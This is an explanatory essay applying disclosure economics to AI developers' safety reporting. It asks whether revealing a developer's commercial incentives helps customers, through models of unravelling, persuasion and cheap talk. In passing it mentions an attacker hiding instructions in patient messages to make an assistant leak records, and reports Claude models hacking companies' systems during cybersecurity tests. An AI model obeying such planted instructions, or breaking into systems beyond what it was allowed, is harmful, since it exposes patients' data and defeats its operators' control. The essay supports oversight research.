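# Disclosing an AI developer's commercial incentives: effects on users and on the sharing of safety findings

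## What is disclosed, to whom, and why motives matter

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test those models for safety themselves, choose which results to publish, and earn money when other firms use the models. People who rely on the results are therefore trusting a source with a stake in what they decide. Investors have the same problem with brokers who work on commission, and patients have it with doctors who take money from drug companies. Regulators in those fields have often responded by requiring incentive disclosure, which makes public how, and how much, an adviser gains from the decisions of the people advised. It is unclear whether such a rule would help people who read AI developers' safety reports. Researchers have not yet tested it on AI developers, so the evidence comes from economic theory, laboratory experiments and older disclosure rules.

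Suppose a firm that sells appointment software to medical clinics wants to add an assistant that reads patients' messages and drafts replies. It must decide whether to build the assistant on one developer's model. Its main worry is that a stranger could hide instructions in a message and trick the assistant into releasing another patient's records. The only safety report on the model comes from the developer, which would collect a fee for every message the assistant reads. The firm is the developer's customer, or "downstream user" in AI governance terms. A health-data regulator reads the same report to decide whether to investigate, demand more tests, or take no action.

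### Two kinds of disclosure

Incentive disclosure covers who owns the developer, what each product earns, how the company pays the managers who approve releases, and which investors also resell its models or sell it computing power. Investors learn some of this long before customers do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors before its stock-market listing that annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It later published figures in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company-research vendor, cites third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion from that filing.

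A company-wide total is of little use to the clinic-software firm, which already knew that the developer wants sales. The firm doesn't know how much the developer gains from this model compared with a cheaper one. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2021) describes investors in the same position, who understand that brokers receive commissions but may not know the commission on each product. Economists call an adviser's motives hidden when clients lack this product-level detail, even if they know that the adviser has an incentive to sell.

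Findings disclosure means sharing safety results and incidents. Developers do this mainly through system cards, which are published reports on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. They also publish risk reports, which assess how much danger their models pose, and reports of particular incidents. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that some Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Much of this disclosure is still at the developer's discretion. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) concluded that an American company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it unless there is a data breach, harm to consumers or some other legal trigger.

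Either kind of disclosure can go to some audiences and not others. A developer may give a regulator full results, its customers a summary and the public nothing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks for a timeline showing which audiences received results at each stage. The choice of audience can also affect whether there are findings to share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host reviews by outside evaluators if less becomes public, but the public then cannot judge a review's scope or quality.

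Incentive disclosure is disputed because it can change how both the customer and the developer behave. The customer may interpret the report better. If the clinic-software firm learns that the developer earns ten times as much from this model as from its smaller one, it can look harder at what the system card omits. Onuchic describes this as the usual intuition behind transparency rules, that people who know an adviser's interests can take the advice with "a grain of salt". But the developer can foresee this reaction and may adjust what it tests and shares. It might publish more to win over sceptical readers, or it might publish less because it no longer gains from sharing selectively, which sometimes happens in Onuchic's model.

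### What it means to be better off

Here, a customer is better off when its decisions better serve its own aims. Trusting the developer more or feeling well informed does not count. The clinic-software firm, for example, is better off if it more often builds on models that protect patients' records and more often rejects those that do not.

Suppose the model's true safety score is 20, 40, 60 or 80, each equally likely, and the firm values an assistant by that score. If the firm's best alternative is worth 45 and it has no information, it builds and gets 50 on average. A full report lets it build at 60 and 80 and take the alternative otherwise, for an average of 57.5. A pass or fail result, with the pass mark at 50, is just as good for this firm because it leads to the same choices. A second firm with an alternative worth 35 would want to build at 40 as well, so it averages 53.75 with the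 full report and 52.5 with pass or fail.

The full report is more informative in the sense economists take from the statistician David Blackwell. One source is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their aims, does at least as well with it. Onuchic uses an equivalent test based on the reader's estimates. With no report, the estimate is always 50. With pass or fail it is 30 or 70, and with the full report it is 20, 40, 60 or 80. A more informative source spreads the estimates further apart but leaves their average at 50. Some pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, a customer who wants to avoid the worst models does better with a report that reveals only whether the score is 20, while one who will accept only the best does better with a report that reveals only whether it is 80.

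### Evidence, talk and commitment

How much a reader can learn from an interested party depends on what that party can fake. Verifiable evidence is information that its holder can withhold but not falsify. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the examples of a diamond's weight and the number of oranges in a box, which a buyer can check after the sale at almost no cost. A promise that a product will "make the buyer happy" is not verifiable. Statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check are called cheap talk. They can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing. But a developer that wants the sale regardless of the model's quality would say "we take security seriously" either way, so the clinic-software firm learns nothing from the statement.

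Some claims in safety reports are easier to check than others. Any customer can rerun a public test, but a score on a private test is much harder to check and may come from an earlier version of the model than the one on sale. Laws against deceptive claims help somewhat, because a developer that lies risks penalties even where its claims are difficult to check. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI.

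Under commitment, the adviser fixes a disclosure rule before seeing the evidence and keeps to it. The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*. A prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty and initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but can choose what kind of investigation to run. Suppose the chosen investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins 60 cases out of 100 without lying, even though the judge knows how the investigation works.

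An AI developer's safety framework is a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will report. These policies vary in how firmly they commit the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chipmaker Nvidia, which also develops models, half marks for sharing its evaluation results. Nvidia promises to include "all relevant data" from its risk evaluations in its model cards, partly to help customers integrate the models safely, but does not specifically promise to share the results.

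### Unravelling

Grossman and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why, in a simple enough market, a developer with poor results cannot pass for average by staying quiet. In the earlier example of four equally likely scores, each developer knows its own score and can publish or withhold it but cannot alter it. Readers treat a withheld score as equal to the average of all the scores that developers withhold.

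| Scores still withheld | Value readers put on silence | Who now prefers to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | Developers with 60 or 80 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | Developers with 40 |
| 20 | 20 | No one gains by publishing or by silence |

Readers end up treating silence as a score of 20, so they know every score, including the unpublished one. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman reaches the same result in one step, using the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller claims "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

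In Milgrom's general proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The seller has therefore hidden nothing that matters to the purchase.

If AI developers met these conditions, a law against false statements would make mandatory safety reports unnecessary. But the argument assumes that the buyer knows what the seller wants. The buyer of apples reads "at least six" as six only because a seller always gains from a higher count.

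### Why it often fails

Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) reviewed evidence, mainly from health care, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not occur. It has not occurred among Chinese AI developers. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, a 2026 article in China Economic Review, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results published by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested some of these models privately, and the count does not separate those from models that were never tested.

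That uncertainty is one of the standard explanations. Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have no evidence, those with bad evidence can hide among them. *Certification Design with Common Values* sets this result against the unravelling argument. Suppose that half of all developers have never tested their models, and that the untested models are no worse on average than the tested ones. Developers with scores of 60 or 80 still publish, but a silent developer is now assumed to score about 43. A developer with 40 therefore does better to keep quiet, and so does one with 20, which is assumed to have more than twice its true score.

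Disclosure may also burden the developer, which has to prepare the material, and a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers or give a competitor something to quote. If publishing is equivalent to losing 15 points, the developer with 40 ends up with 25 by publishing and 30 by staying silent, so unravelling stops there.

Or readers may be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company's purchasing staff may be warier than experimental subjects, but they choose a model only occasionally and may never learn what its developer left out. If they keep valuing a model at 50 when its developer is silent,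 a firm with an alternative worth 45 will build on that model and get 30 on average.

Even a wary reader has to be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his result in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no customer can do with a system card. He also analyses a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many data points, in which case the seller reports the most favourable few. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those, but does not learn what they are. The clinic-software firm, with one engineer and a week to read a long system card, is in a similar position.

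Sellers may also be unsure what their audience would count as good news. A model that refuses many borderline requests might please the health-data regulator and annoy the clinics. Bond and Zeng (2018) study this kind of uncertainty in *Silence is Safest* and cite a finding that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings do not display them.

The effect of commitment depends on whether the sender can lie. The prosecutor from the earlier example could do just as well with evidence that nobody can falsify, by promising in advance to publish four in seven of the results that clear a defendant and nothing else. The judge would then convict whenever the prosecutor stayed silent, which would send 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants to prison. Without the promise, the prosecutor would hide every result that clears someone, the judge would treat silence as a sign of innocence, and only the 30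 guilty would go to prison. Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, analyze verifiable and falsifiable evidence in one framework. More commitment reduces the information that gets through when evidence is verifiable, and increases it when the sender is free to lie. Their laboratory subjects moved in the predicted direction in both cases, though some senders behaved as if they could not commit at all.

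Finally, the reader may not know the developer's motive. Suppose the developer loses money on every customer of its small model and would rather sell the large one. It then has a reason to withhold a good score for the small model. If the clinic-software firm finds no score, it cannot tell whether the developer is hiding a bad result on a product it wants to sell or a good result on one it would rather not sell. As Onuchic points out, silence then doesn't necessarily mean bad news, and the chain of inferences that forces developers to publish may never start.

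## A model in which revealing motives reduces what an adviser shares

Onuchic (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2025) builds a model around this ambiguity. The adviser decides in advance what it will keep quiet about, and so controls what customers can infer from its silence. A rule that forces it to reveal its motives can either increase or reduce the information customers receive, depending on how they respond to good and bad news and on whether the adviser can bind itself to a disclosure rule.

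### The adviser's problem

The model has one adviser, one customer and one product. The product's value to the customer is x, and its profitability to the adviser is y. For the clinic-software firm, x would be the true safety score of the AI model on offer, and y would be the developer's margin on the sale. Both the adviser and the customer know how common each combination of x and y is, but the customer sees neither number. The adviser has verifiable evidence that reveals x.

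Before it sees x or y, the adviser commits to a disclosure rule d(x, y), which sets the probability of publishing for every combination. This probability can differ between a high-margin and a low-margin product with the same safety score. The customer knows the rule. If the adviser publishes, the customer's estimate of the value is x. If it doesn't publish, the estimate is s, the average value of all the products about which the adviser stays silent under the rule. The customer buys with a probability p that rises with the estimate, and the graph of p against the estimate is the demand curve. The adviser earns y from a sale and nothing otherwise.

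Let P(y) be the chance that a product with profitability y sells under a given rule. The adviser's expected payoff is the average of y times P(y), which Onuchic splits into two parts:

E[y · P(y)] = E[y] · E[P(y)] + Cov[y, P(y)]

The first part is the average margin multiplied by the overall chance of a sale. The second is the covariance between margin and sales, which is positive when high-margin products sell more often than low-margin ones. An adviser that raises the second part by choosing what to publish is steering its customers. Steering can lower the first part by reducing total sales.

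### Why the best rule hides some good news

Suppose the developer earns either 10 or 1 from a sale, the safety score is either 80 or 20, and all four combinations are equally likely. Demand is a straight line, so an estimate of 80 produces a sale 80% of the time. The developer does best with this rule:

| Profit from a sale | Score | What the developer does | Chance of a sale | Chance if it published every score |
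|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | Publishes | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 20 | Stays silent | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | Stays silent | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | Publishes | 20% | 20% |

The two withheld scores average 50, so the customer buys half the time when the developer says nothing. Compared with publishing everything, withholding these scores lowers the chance of a sale by 30 percentage points for a product that earns the developer 1 and raises it by 30 points for a product that earns 10. The developer's average payoff rises from 2.75 to about 3.43, even though the overall chance of a sale stays at 50%.

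Hiding only the bad score on the high-margin product would achieve nothing, because customers would know that silence meant a score of 20. The developer has to withhold a good score too, so that customers draw a less negative conclusion from its silence.

Onuchic's first theorem shows that the best rule follows this pattern, which Onuchic calls aligned disclosure, whatever the shape of demand. The adviser publishes good news about products that are profitable enough and bad news about products that are unprofitable enough, and withholds the rest. The proof starts with any rule that breaks the pattern and changes which products the adviser publishes scores for. The share of products published at each score stays the same, but the good scores published are now those of the most profitable products, and the bad scores those of the least profitable. Customers end up with the same estimates in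 the same proportions, so total sales don't change. More of those sales are of profitable products, so the covariance is higher.

How profitable is "enough" depends on the demand curve. Publishing a score x on a product with profitability y changes the adviser's payoff in proportion to

y · [p(x) − p(s)] − m · p′(s) · (x − s)

where m is the average profitability of the products the adviser stays silent about, and p′(s) is the slope of the demand curve at s. The first term is the effect on sales of this product. The second is the effect on every other product in the silent group. If the adviser takes a good score out of that group, s falls and all the products that rely on silence sell less often. If it takes out a bad score, they sell more often. The adviser publishes when the whole expression is positive. With straight-line demand, this happens when x is above s and y is above m, or when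 both are below.

Uncertainty about motives has a similar effect in *Truth and Deception* (2026), which models a sender that can lie but incurs a penalty for it. Reporting lets the sender link its audience's beliefs to how much it stands to gain on that occasion. If the sender's average motive is no larger than the uncertainty about it, the sender prefers any informative equilibrium with a positive penalty for lying to one that reveals nothing.

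### What transparency changes

Now suppose a regulator makes the developer show its margin on each product. The clinic-software firm can then interpret silence differently depending on the margin. In the four-case example, silence about a product that earns the developer 10 can only mean a score of 20, and the good score that the developer withheld in another case no longer raises the firm's estimate. The developer can no longer steer the firm, because each level of profitability is now a separate problem in which the developer wants to sell as often as it can.

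The shape of demand determines whether the developer does this by publishing or by keeping quiet. Suppose all products have the same margin and are equally likely to score 20 or 80 (0.2 or 0.8 as fractions). If the developer commits to silence, customers estimate a score of 0.5.

| Demand curve | Chance of a sale if it publishes both scores | Chance of a sale if it publishes neither |
|---|---|---|
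| Convex, p = x² | 4% or 64%, on average 34% | 25% |
| Concave, p = 2x − x² | 36% or 96%, on average 66% | 75% |

With convex demand, a good score attracts more customers than a bad score drives away, so the developer publishes everything. With concave demand the reverse is true, and the developer publishes nothing. Onuchic's second theorem shows more generally that the developer publishes a score if the demand curve at that score lies above the curve's tangent at s. A convex curve lies above all its tangents and a concave curve lies below them, so the result is full disclosure or none. With straight-line demand, the developer is indifferent between publishing and withholding.

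When motives are hidden, the developer publishes some scores and withholds others. If demand is concave, it would maximise total sales by publishing nothing, but it publishes some scores to steer customers. In the four-case example with the concave curve from the table, publishing half the scores earns the developer about 4.55 per product, against 4.13 for publishing none. A transparency rule would therefore cut the share of scores customers see from half to none. If demand is convex, the developer withholds some scores to steer customers, and transparency removes that reason for withholding them. Onuchic notes that these conclusions also hold if the adviser can commit to any kind of signal, such as a pass or fail grade. An earlier version of the paper, Onuchic (2021), adds that transparency can dissuade the seller from acquiring the evidence at all.

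Onuchic explains the shape of demand by the customer's alternatives. Suppose the customer buys whenever its estimate of the product's value, x, exceeds the value of its best alternative, which the adviser can't see. The probability of a sale, p, is then the probability that the best alternative is worth less than x. If there is one alternative, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, demand is a straight line. With two such alternatives, both have to be worth less than x, so p = x², and each further rival makes the curve more convex. The concave curve p = 2x − x² would describe a customer who can only get the worse of two such alternatives. Onuchic concludes that mandatory transparency works in very competitive markets but may not work where customers have few other options. However, you can't tell which case applies just by counting rivals, because the curve also depends on how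 good their products are.

Real demand may be convex over one range of scores and concave over another. Onuchic shows that for scores close to s, only the curvature near s matters, as long as customers put the same value on silence with and without transparency. Under that condition, whatever the curvature, transparency never reduces the publication of bad news about high-margin products or good news about low-margin ones. It also never increases the publication of good news about high-margin products or bad news about low-margin ones. With concave demand, however, the developer publishes no bad news about its high-margin products under either regime, so transparency doesn't help a customer who mainly fears dangerous flaws in the developer's most lucrative model.

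### Two worked examples

Onuchic solves the model for two cases in which value and profitability are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With the concave curve p = 2x − x², customers value a product at s = 0.5397 when the adviser is silent about it, and these products have an average profitability of m = 0.5402. The adviser publishes a good score only if profitability is above a threshold, and a bad score only if profitability is below it. The threshold rises with the score, from 0.34 for the worst possible score to 0.54 at s. It passes 1 at a score of about 0.96, so the adviser never publishes its very best results. It gains more by withholding them, because this raises the value customers place on the products it is silent about.

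With the convex curve p = x², s is 0.5824 and m is 0.5098. The threshold now falls as the score rises, from 1 for scores near zero to about 0.38 for a perfect score. The adviser shares most very bad and very good results, and most of the results it hides have middling scores.

Onuchic reports that with concave demand, the adviser earns 0.3907 when its motives are hidden and 0.375 under transparency, where it publishes nothing. With convex demand, it earns 0.1885 with hidden motives and 0.1667 under transparency, where it publishes everything. Recalculating the hidden-motive payoffs from the thresholds gives 0.3903 and 0.1822, so the printed 0.1885 appears to be slightly too high. The adviser prefers hidden motives in both cases with either set of figures.

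Hidden motives change the adviser's payoff through total sales and through steering, by almost the same amounts in the two examples. With concave demand, they reduce the overall chance of a sale from 75% to about 73%, which lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.011, and steering raises it by 0.026. With convex demand, the chance of a sale falls from 33% to 31%, which lowers the payoff by 0.010, and steering again raises it by 0.026.

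Onuchic ranks the two regimes by how informative they are but doesn't calculate how much the customer gains. The figures below are new calculations based on the paper's thresholds and its account of demand, in which the customer chooses between the product and a private alternative. A slightly higher estimate matters only if the customer buys the product, so the benefit of a small increase is its size times the chance of a purchase. The value of an estimate e is therefore the area under the demand curve up to e, which is e³/3 with convex demand and e² − e³/3 with concave demand.

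With no evidence, the customer's estimate is always 0.5, and the area is 1/24 with convex demand and 5/24 with concave demand. With full evidence, the estimate equals the true value, and the area averages 2/24 with convex demand and 6/24 with concave demand. Full evidence is therefore worth 1/24 to the customer in both examples, so 1/24 is a convenient unit for comparing them.

| | Concave demand, hidden motives | Concave demand, transparency | Convex demand, hidden motives | Convex demand, transparency |
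|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the adviser is silent | 65% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Overall chance of a sale | 73% | 75% | 31% | 33% |
| Customer's gain, as a share of the gain from full evidence | 30% | 0% | 72% | 100% |

Transparency reduces the customer's benefit by 30 points in one market and raises it by 28 in the other. The adviser sells slightly more often under transparency in both, so a regulator could not tell the two markets apart from sales figures. Even without transparency, the customer in the concave market gets less than a third of the benefit the evidence could provide. Requiring the adviser to publish the evidence itself would raise that share to 100%.

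### When profit is a clue to safety

The zero in the concave case depends on a condition that Onuchic states: the average value is the same at every level of profitability, or E[x|y] = E[x]. Under that condition and concave demand, transparency makes the adviser less informative. If the condition fails, the customer can learn something about value from the margin, which a transparency rule reveals even when the adviser publishes no scores.

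Suppose nine in ten high-margin models score 20 and nine in ten low-margin models score 80, perhaps because safety work is expensive. Without reading any report, a customer who learns that the developer has a high margin on a model expects a score of 26, and one who learns that the margin is low expects 74. With motives hidden, the rule from the four-case example would reveal a score only one time in ten, because high margins rarely coincide with high scores. The other nine times, the customer would estimate 50.

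In this example, a customer whose alternative is worth 50 gains an average of 12 points over having no information when motives are disclosed, compared with 1.5 points when they are hidden. But a customer whose alternative is worth 76 does better with hidden motives, since it would switch only after seeing a published 80. Neither regime is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, so the general result no longer applies.

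This condition is unnecessary when demand is convex, because the adviser then publishes everything and the margin adds no information. The analysis also applies to evidence that measures value imperfectly, as safety tests do, if the margin adds no information about value beyond what that evidence provides.

### If the adviser cannot commit

Onuchic also solves a version in which the adviser sees x and y before deciding whether to publish. In this version, an adviser that profits from a sale publishes any score above s and withholds any score below it, regardless of the size of its margin or the shape of demand. If every sale is profitable, silence unravels as it does in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, with or without a transparency rule. This would happen in both worked examples, where profitability is never negative.

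If the adviser would lose money on some sales, as the developer did on its small model in the earlier example, it still keeps some findings to itself. It publishes all the good news about profitable products and all the bad news about loss-making ones, and customers don't assume the worst when it says nothing.

For instance, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one product in ten sells at a loss, whatever its score. In equilibrium, customers treat silence as a score of 25. The adviser is silent 30% of the time, and three-quarters of those silences conceal a bad score on a profitable product. A small share of loss-making products thus lets the adviser hide a much larger number of bad results. With the concave demand curve used earlier, customers get 72% of the gain from full evidence.

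Under a transparency rule, customers can see whether a sale is profitable, so they know which way the adviser is biased. At each level of profitability, they can then infer that a silent adviser is withholding information that goes against that bias, so staying silent no longer helps the adviser. Onuchic proves that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, whatever the shape of demand. In the example just given, the customer's share rises from 72% to 100%.

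In this version, transparency never hurts the customer. It can backfire in Onuchic's model only if the adviser can keep withholding results even after it has seen them and would rather publish them.

### Could the adviser keep to its rule?

Onuchic defends the assumption of commitment with a test that Lin and Liu proposed in *Credible Persuasion* (2022). They observe that outsiders often can't see how a sender chooses its messages but can see how often it sends each one. Universities, for example, publish their grade distributions. Lin and Liu call a disclosure policy credible if the sender cannot gain by reassigning messages while keeping the frequencies the same.

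One of their examples is a used-car dealer who promises to pass every good car and three in seven bad ones, the same proportions as in the prosecutor's investigation. The promise isn't credible because the dealer would rather be left with an unsold good car than an unsold bad one. The dealer therefore fails the good cars and passes bad ones in their place, and buyers don't notice because the pass rate is still 60%. A school that made the same promise about its students would keep it if it cared more about placing strong students than weak ones.

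Onuchic's adviser passes this test. It can't falsify a score, so it can preserve the frequencies only by swapping products that have the same score. For example, it could publish a score of 80 for a less profitable product and hide an 80 for a more profitable one. Such a swap would weaken the steering the rule was designed for, so the adviser has no reason to make it.

The argument is sound, but the test is lenient when evidence is verifiable. It leaves out the simplest deviation, which is to publish a good score that the rule requires the developer to hide. In the four-case example, a developer with an 80 on its low-margin product could raise the chance of a sale from 50% to 80% by publishing the score. Lin and Liu don't count this as an undetectable deviation because it changes the frequencies. In the game they use to justify excluding it, customers who see unexpected frequencies can treat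 every message as uninformative. That is a reasonable response to inflated grades, but it makes little sense for a customer who can see a verified score of 80.

Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows how customers in a long relationship could enforce the frequencies themselves. They set a quota for each message and, once the sender has used it up, respond as if they had received a different message. This works for cheap talk because its messages mean only what customers take them to mean, but with verifiable evidence customers would have to ignore a score they had seen and could check.

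The frequencies must also be visible. Lin and Liu's result holds exactly only for an unlimited number of cases, and approximately for a large number. A customer who has seen only a few of a developer's releases can't tell whether the developer changed its rule or had a run of good scores.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives a stricter condition. An outcome can survive without commitment only if, for every possible piece of evidence, the sender does at least as well as it would by revealing everything. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) reaches a similar requirement, that the sender must not gain by disclosing more afterwards. Onuchic's rule fails the stricter condition whenever the adviser hides a good score on a product that earns it anything. The complete silence that transparency produces under concave demand also fails it. In the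 worked example, a developer with a perfect score sells 75% of the time if it stays quiet and every time if it publishes.

Titova and Zhang also identify a situation in which silence is easier to sustain. If the customer can only buy or not buy, and the seller knows what would persuade the customer, a seller with excellent evidence may be willing to let the customer think its evidence is mediocre. For example, a firm with an alternative worth 45 will build on a model it believes to be worth 50, so a developer with a score of 80 gains nothing by disclosing it. The developer is tempted to publish when customers have different or unknown alternatives, because some of them will buy only if they believe the model is worth 80. Onuchic assumes customers of this kind by using a smooth demand curve.

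Concern for its reputation might make the adviser keep to its rule instead. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a sender that faces a series of customers, each of whom can check its record. A patient sender can do as well as one with full commitment only if its best policy involves no randomising and later customers learn exactly what it knew. Onuchic's rule involves no randomising, but customers would also have to learn the score and the margin in every past case where the adviser stayed silent.

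Less detailed records may work better. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that the sender can sustain persuasion without loss if customers see only coarse summary statistics of its record. The 2017 draft cites a 2002 US rule that required brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42%, and prices responded more strongly to the remaining ones.

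A rule of complete silence would be much easier to police, because any published score is a visible breach. In the concave example under transparency, a developer that breaks its silence to publish a perfect score on a product with the highest possible margin gains 0.25 immediately. If customers then interpret all its later silences as bad news, it has to publish everything and earns an average of 0.333 per product instead of 0.375. Breaking its silence is profitable unless the developer expects to sell more than six further products. A long-lived company could therefore have reason to keep quiet about its good results, but it would need a way to tell customers that silence was its policy.

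People seem to find this kind of restraint difficult. In the experiment by Lizzeri and colleagues, senders who could commit and had verifiable evidence revealed more than the theory predicted. A short summary of the experiment reports that subjects found it "easier to lie about bad news than to hide good news". The receivers knew what the sender wanted, as customers would under a transparency rule, so the complete silence that Onuchic's model predicts for concave demand may be hard to maintain in practice.

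## Other models of advice, and the decision to test at all

Other economists have found that a rule revealing an adviser's motives can backfire even without the commitment that Onuchic's result requires. Their models change what the adviser can say, how much it knows, or who pays it. Some of these models also don't assume that evidence already exists, because a developer that expects to gain less from a test may not run it.

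In the first two models below, the customer chooses a level instead of deciding whether to buy. Suppose the clinic-software firm has built its assistant and must decide what share of patients' messages it may answer without staff checking the reply. The right share depends on how safe the model is and is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The firm's loss is the square of its error in percentage points, so an error of 20 points is four times as bad as one of 10. If the firm knows nothing about the model's safety, it picks 50%, and its average loss is 833.

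### Cheap talk from an adviser who may lean either way

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, study an expert whose advice is cheap talk. They find that in many situations both the expert and the person advised can do better if the expert's bias stays hidden.

In the clinic-software example, a developer that earns a fee for every message might want the firm to automate 10 points more than is right, while one that mainly fears blame for leaked records might want 10 points less. Suppose the two types are equally likely, the developer knows the right share, and the firm can't check anything the developer says.

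If a rule reveals that the developer leans upward, the firm will discount a precise recommendation, and the developer will exaggerate to make up for the discount. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague advice is credible in this situation. With a lean of 10 points, the best the developer can credibly offer is "low" for a right share below 30% and "high" for a share above it. The firm then automates 15% of messages if the advice is "low" and 65% if it is "high". When the right share is exactly 30%, the developer would like 40%, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either recommendation. The firm's average loss is 308.

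If the lean stays hidden, each developer can ask for the share it wants. A firm that hears "70%" knows the right share is either 60% or 80%, with equal probability, so it chooses 70%. The developer has no reason to exaggerate, since it gets what it asks for. This fails only near the ends of the scale, because the firm never automates less than 10% or more than 90%. The firm is usually wrong by exactly 10 points, and its average loss is 87.

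With a lean of 30 points, disclosure does more damage. Once the firm knows the direction of a lean larger than 25 points, no message is credible, and the firm loses the full 833. If the lean stays hidden, the firm's loss can be as low as 540. These figures are new calculations for the standard case, but they agree with the published findings. Li and Madarász identify situations in which mandatory disclosure prevents any meaningful communication.

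The example depends on the two biases cancelling out. If the firm thought an upward bias much more likely, it would discount the developer's advice, and the developer would start to exaggerate again. Hiding the bias can still help when all the possible advisers are biased in the same direction, but in that case the gain in precision that Li and Madarász report is for the more biased advisers. As with any cheap talk, the two sides also need to want roughly the same thing.

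Even in favourable conditions, the result shows only that hiding the bias can make useful cheap talk possible. If the firm ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to say anything useful, and cheap talk fails whether or not the firm knows about the bias.

### Honest silence under a known bias

In a preliminary working paper, *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) replace cheap talk with verifiable evidence. Their expert may have no evidence, and cannot prove that they have none.

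Suppose half of all developers have tested their model and know the right share for the clinic-software firm, and the rest know nothing. As before, a developer is equally likely to lean 10 points up or 10 points down. If the firm doesn't know which way the developer leans, it responds to silence by automating 50% of messages. A developer that has evidence and leans upward then stays silent when the right share is between 30% and 50%. Below 30% it prefers to report. If the right share is 20%, the developer would like the firm to automate 30%. Reporting leads the firm to automate 20%, which is 10 points too low for the developer, while silence leads it to automate 50%, which is 20 points too high. A developer that has evidence and leans downward stays silent between 50% and 70%.

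Now suppose the firm learns that the developer leans upward. When the developer is silent, the firm suspects it is hiding a low number, so the firm automates 48% instead of 50%. The developer now stays silent when the right share is between 28% and 48%. This range is still 20 points wide, so the firm gets no more evidence than before. But when the developer is silent because it has no evidence, the best choice is 50%, and the firm now misses it by 2 points. If the developer leans downward, the firm automates 52% and makes the same mistake in the other direction.

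The table shows the firm's average loss for three sizes of lean, calculated from Li and Liu's formulas.

| Size of lean | Loss if the direction is hidden | Loss if it is disclosed | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 432 | 0.5% higher |
| 20.7 points | 535 | 572 | 6.9% higher |
| 25 points | 625 | 572 | 8.5% lower |

Disclosure starts to help when the lean is large because the range of shares the developer stays silent about stops growing. A developer known to lean upward by 20.7 points already stays silent about every share below 41.4%, and a larger lean can't widen that range. If the lean is hidden, the range keeps growing and covers everything from 0% to 50% when the lean reaches 25 points. Disclosing the lean and hiding it are equally good at a lean of about 22.7 points.

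This break-even point falls as experts become better informed. It is about 17 points if nine in ten experts have evidence and 9 points if 99 in 100 do. If the expert is certain to have evidence, disclosure always helps, because the firm has no honest silence to misread. In the cheap-talk model, by contrast, disclosure does harm even though the expert always knows the truth.

The damage also depends on how uncertain the firm was about the developer's lean before disclosure. If nine developers in ten lean upward, disclosing a small lean does the firm only 36% as much damage as when the two directions are equally likely. If every developer has the same lean, the firm learns nothing new from disclosure, so it has no effect.

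Disclosure can raise the firm's loss even when the developer's possible leans aren't opposite. If a developer is equally likely to have no lean or to want 20 points more than is right, disclosure raises the loss by about 1.7%. The firm responds to silence differently depending on the motive, although an untested developer's silence means the same thing in both cases. Because losses grow with the square of the error, two unequal errors produce a larger average loss than two equal errors with the same average.

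All these figures depend on the assumption that every right share is equally likely. Li and Liu show that disclosure can help at smaller leans if middling values are more common. Disclosure moves the range in which the developer stays silent away from the middle of the scale. In that case fewer cases fall within that range, so the developer conceals less often.

Li and Liu also find that the expert always prefers to keep the bias hidden, so the firm can't expect developers to volunteer it. They assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, which many people fail to do. They suggest that this failure could further weaken the case for disclosure, because the benefit of disclosure comes from sceptical readers putting pressure on a silent expert.

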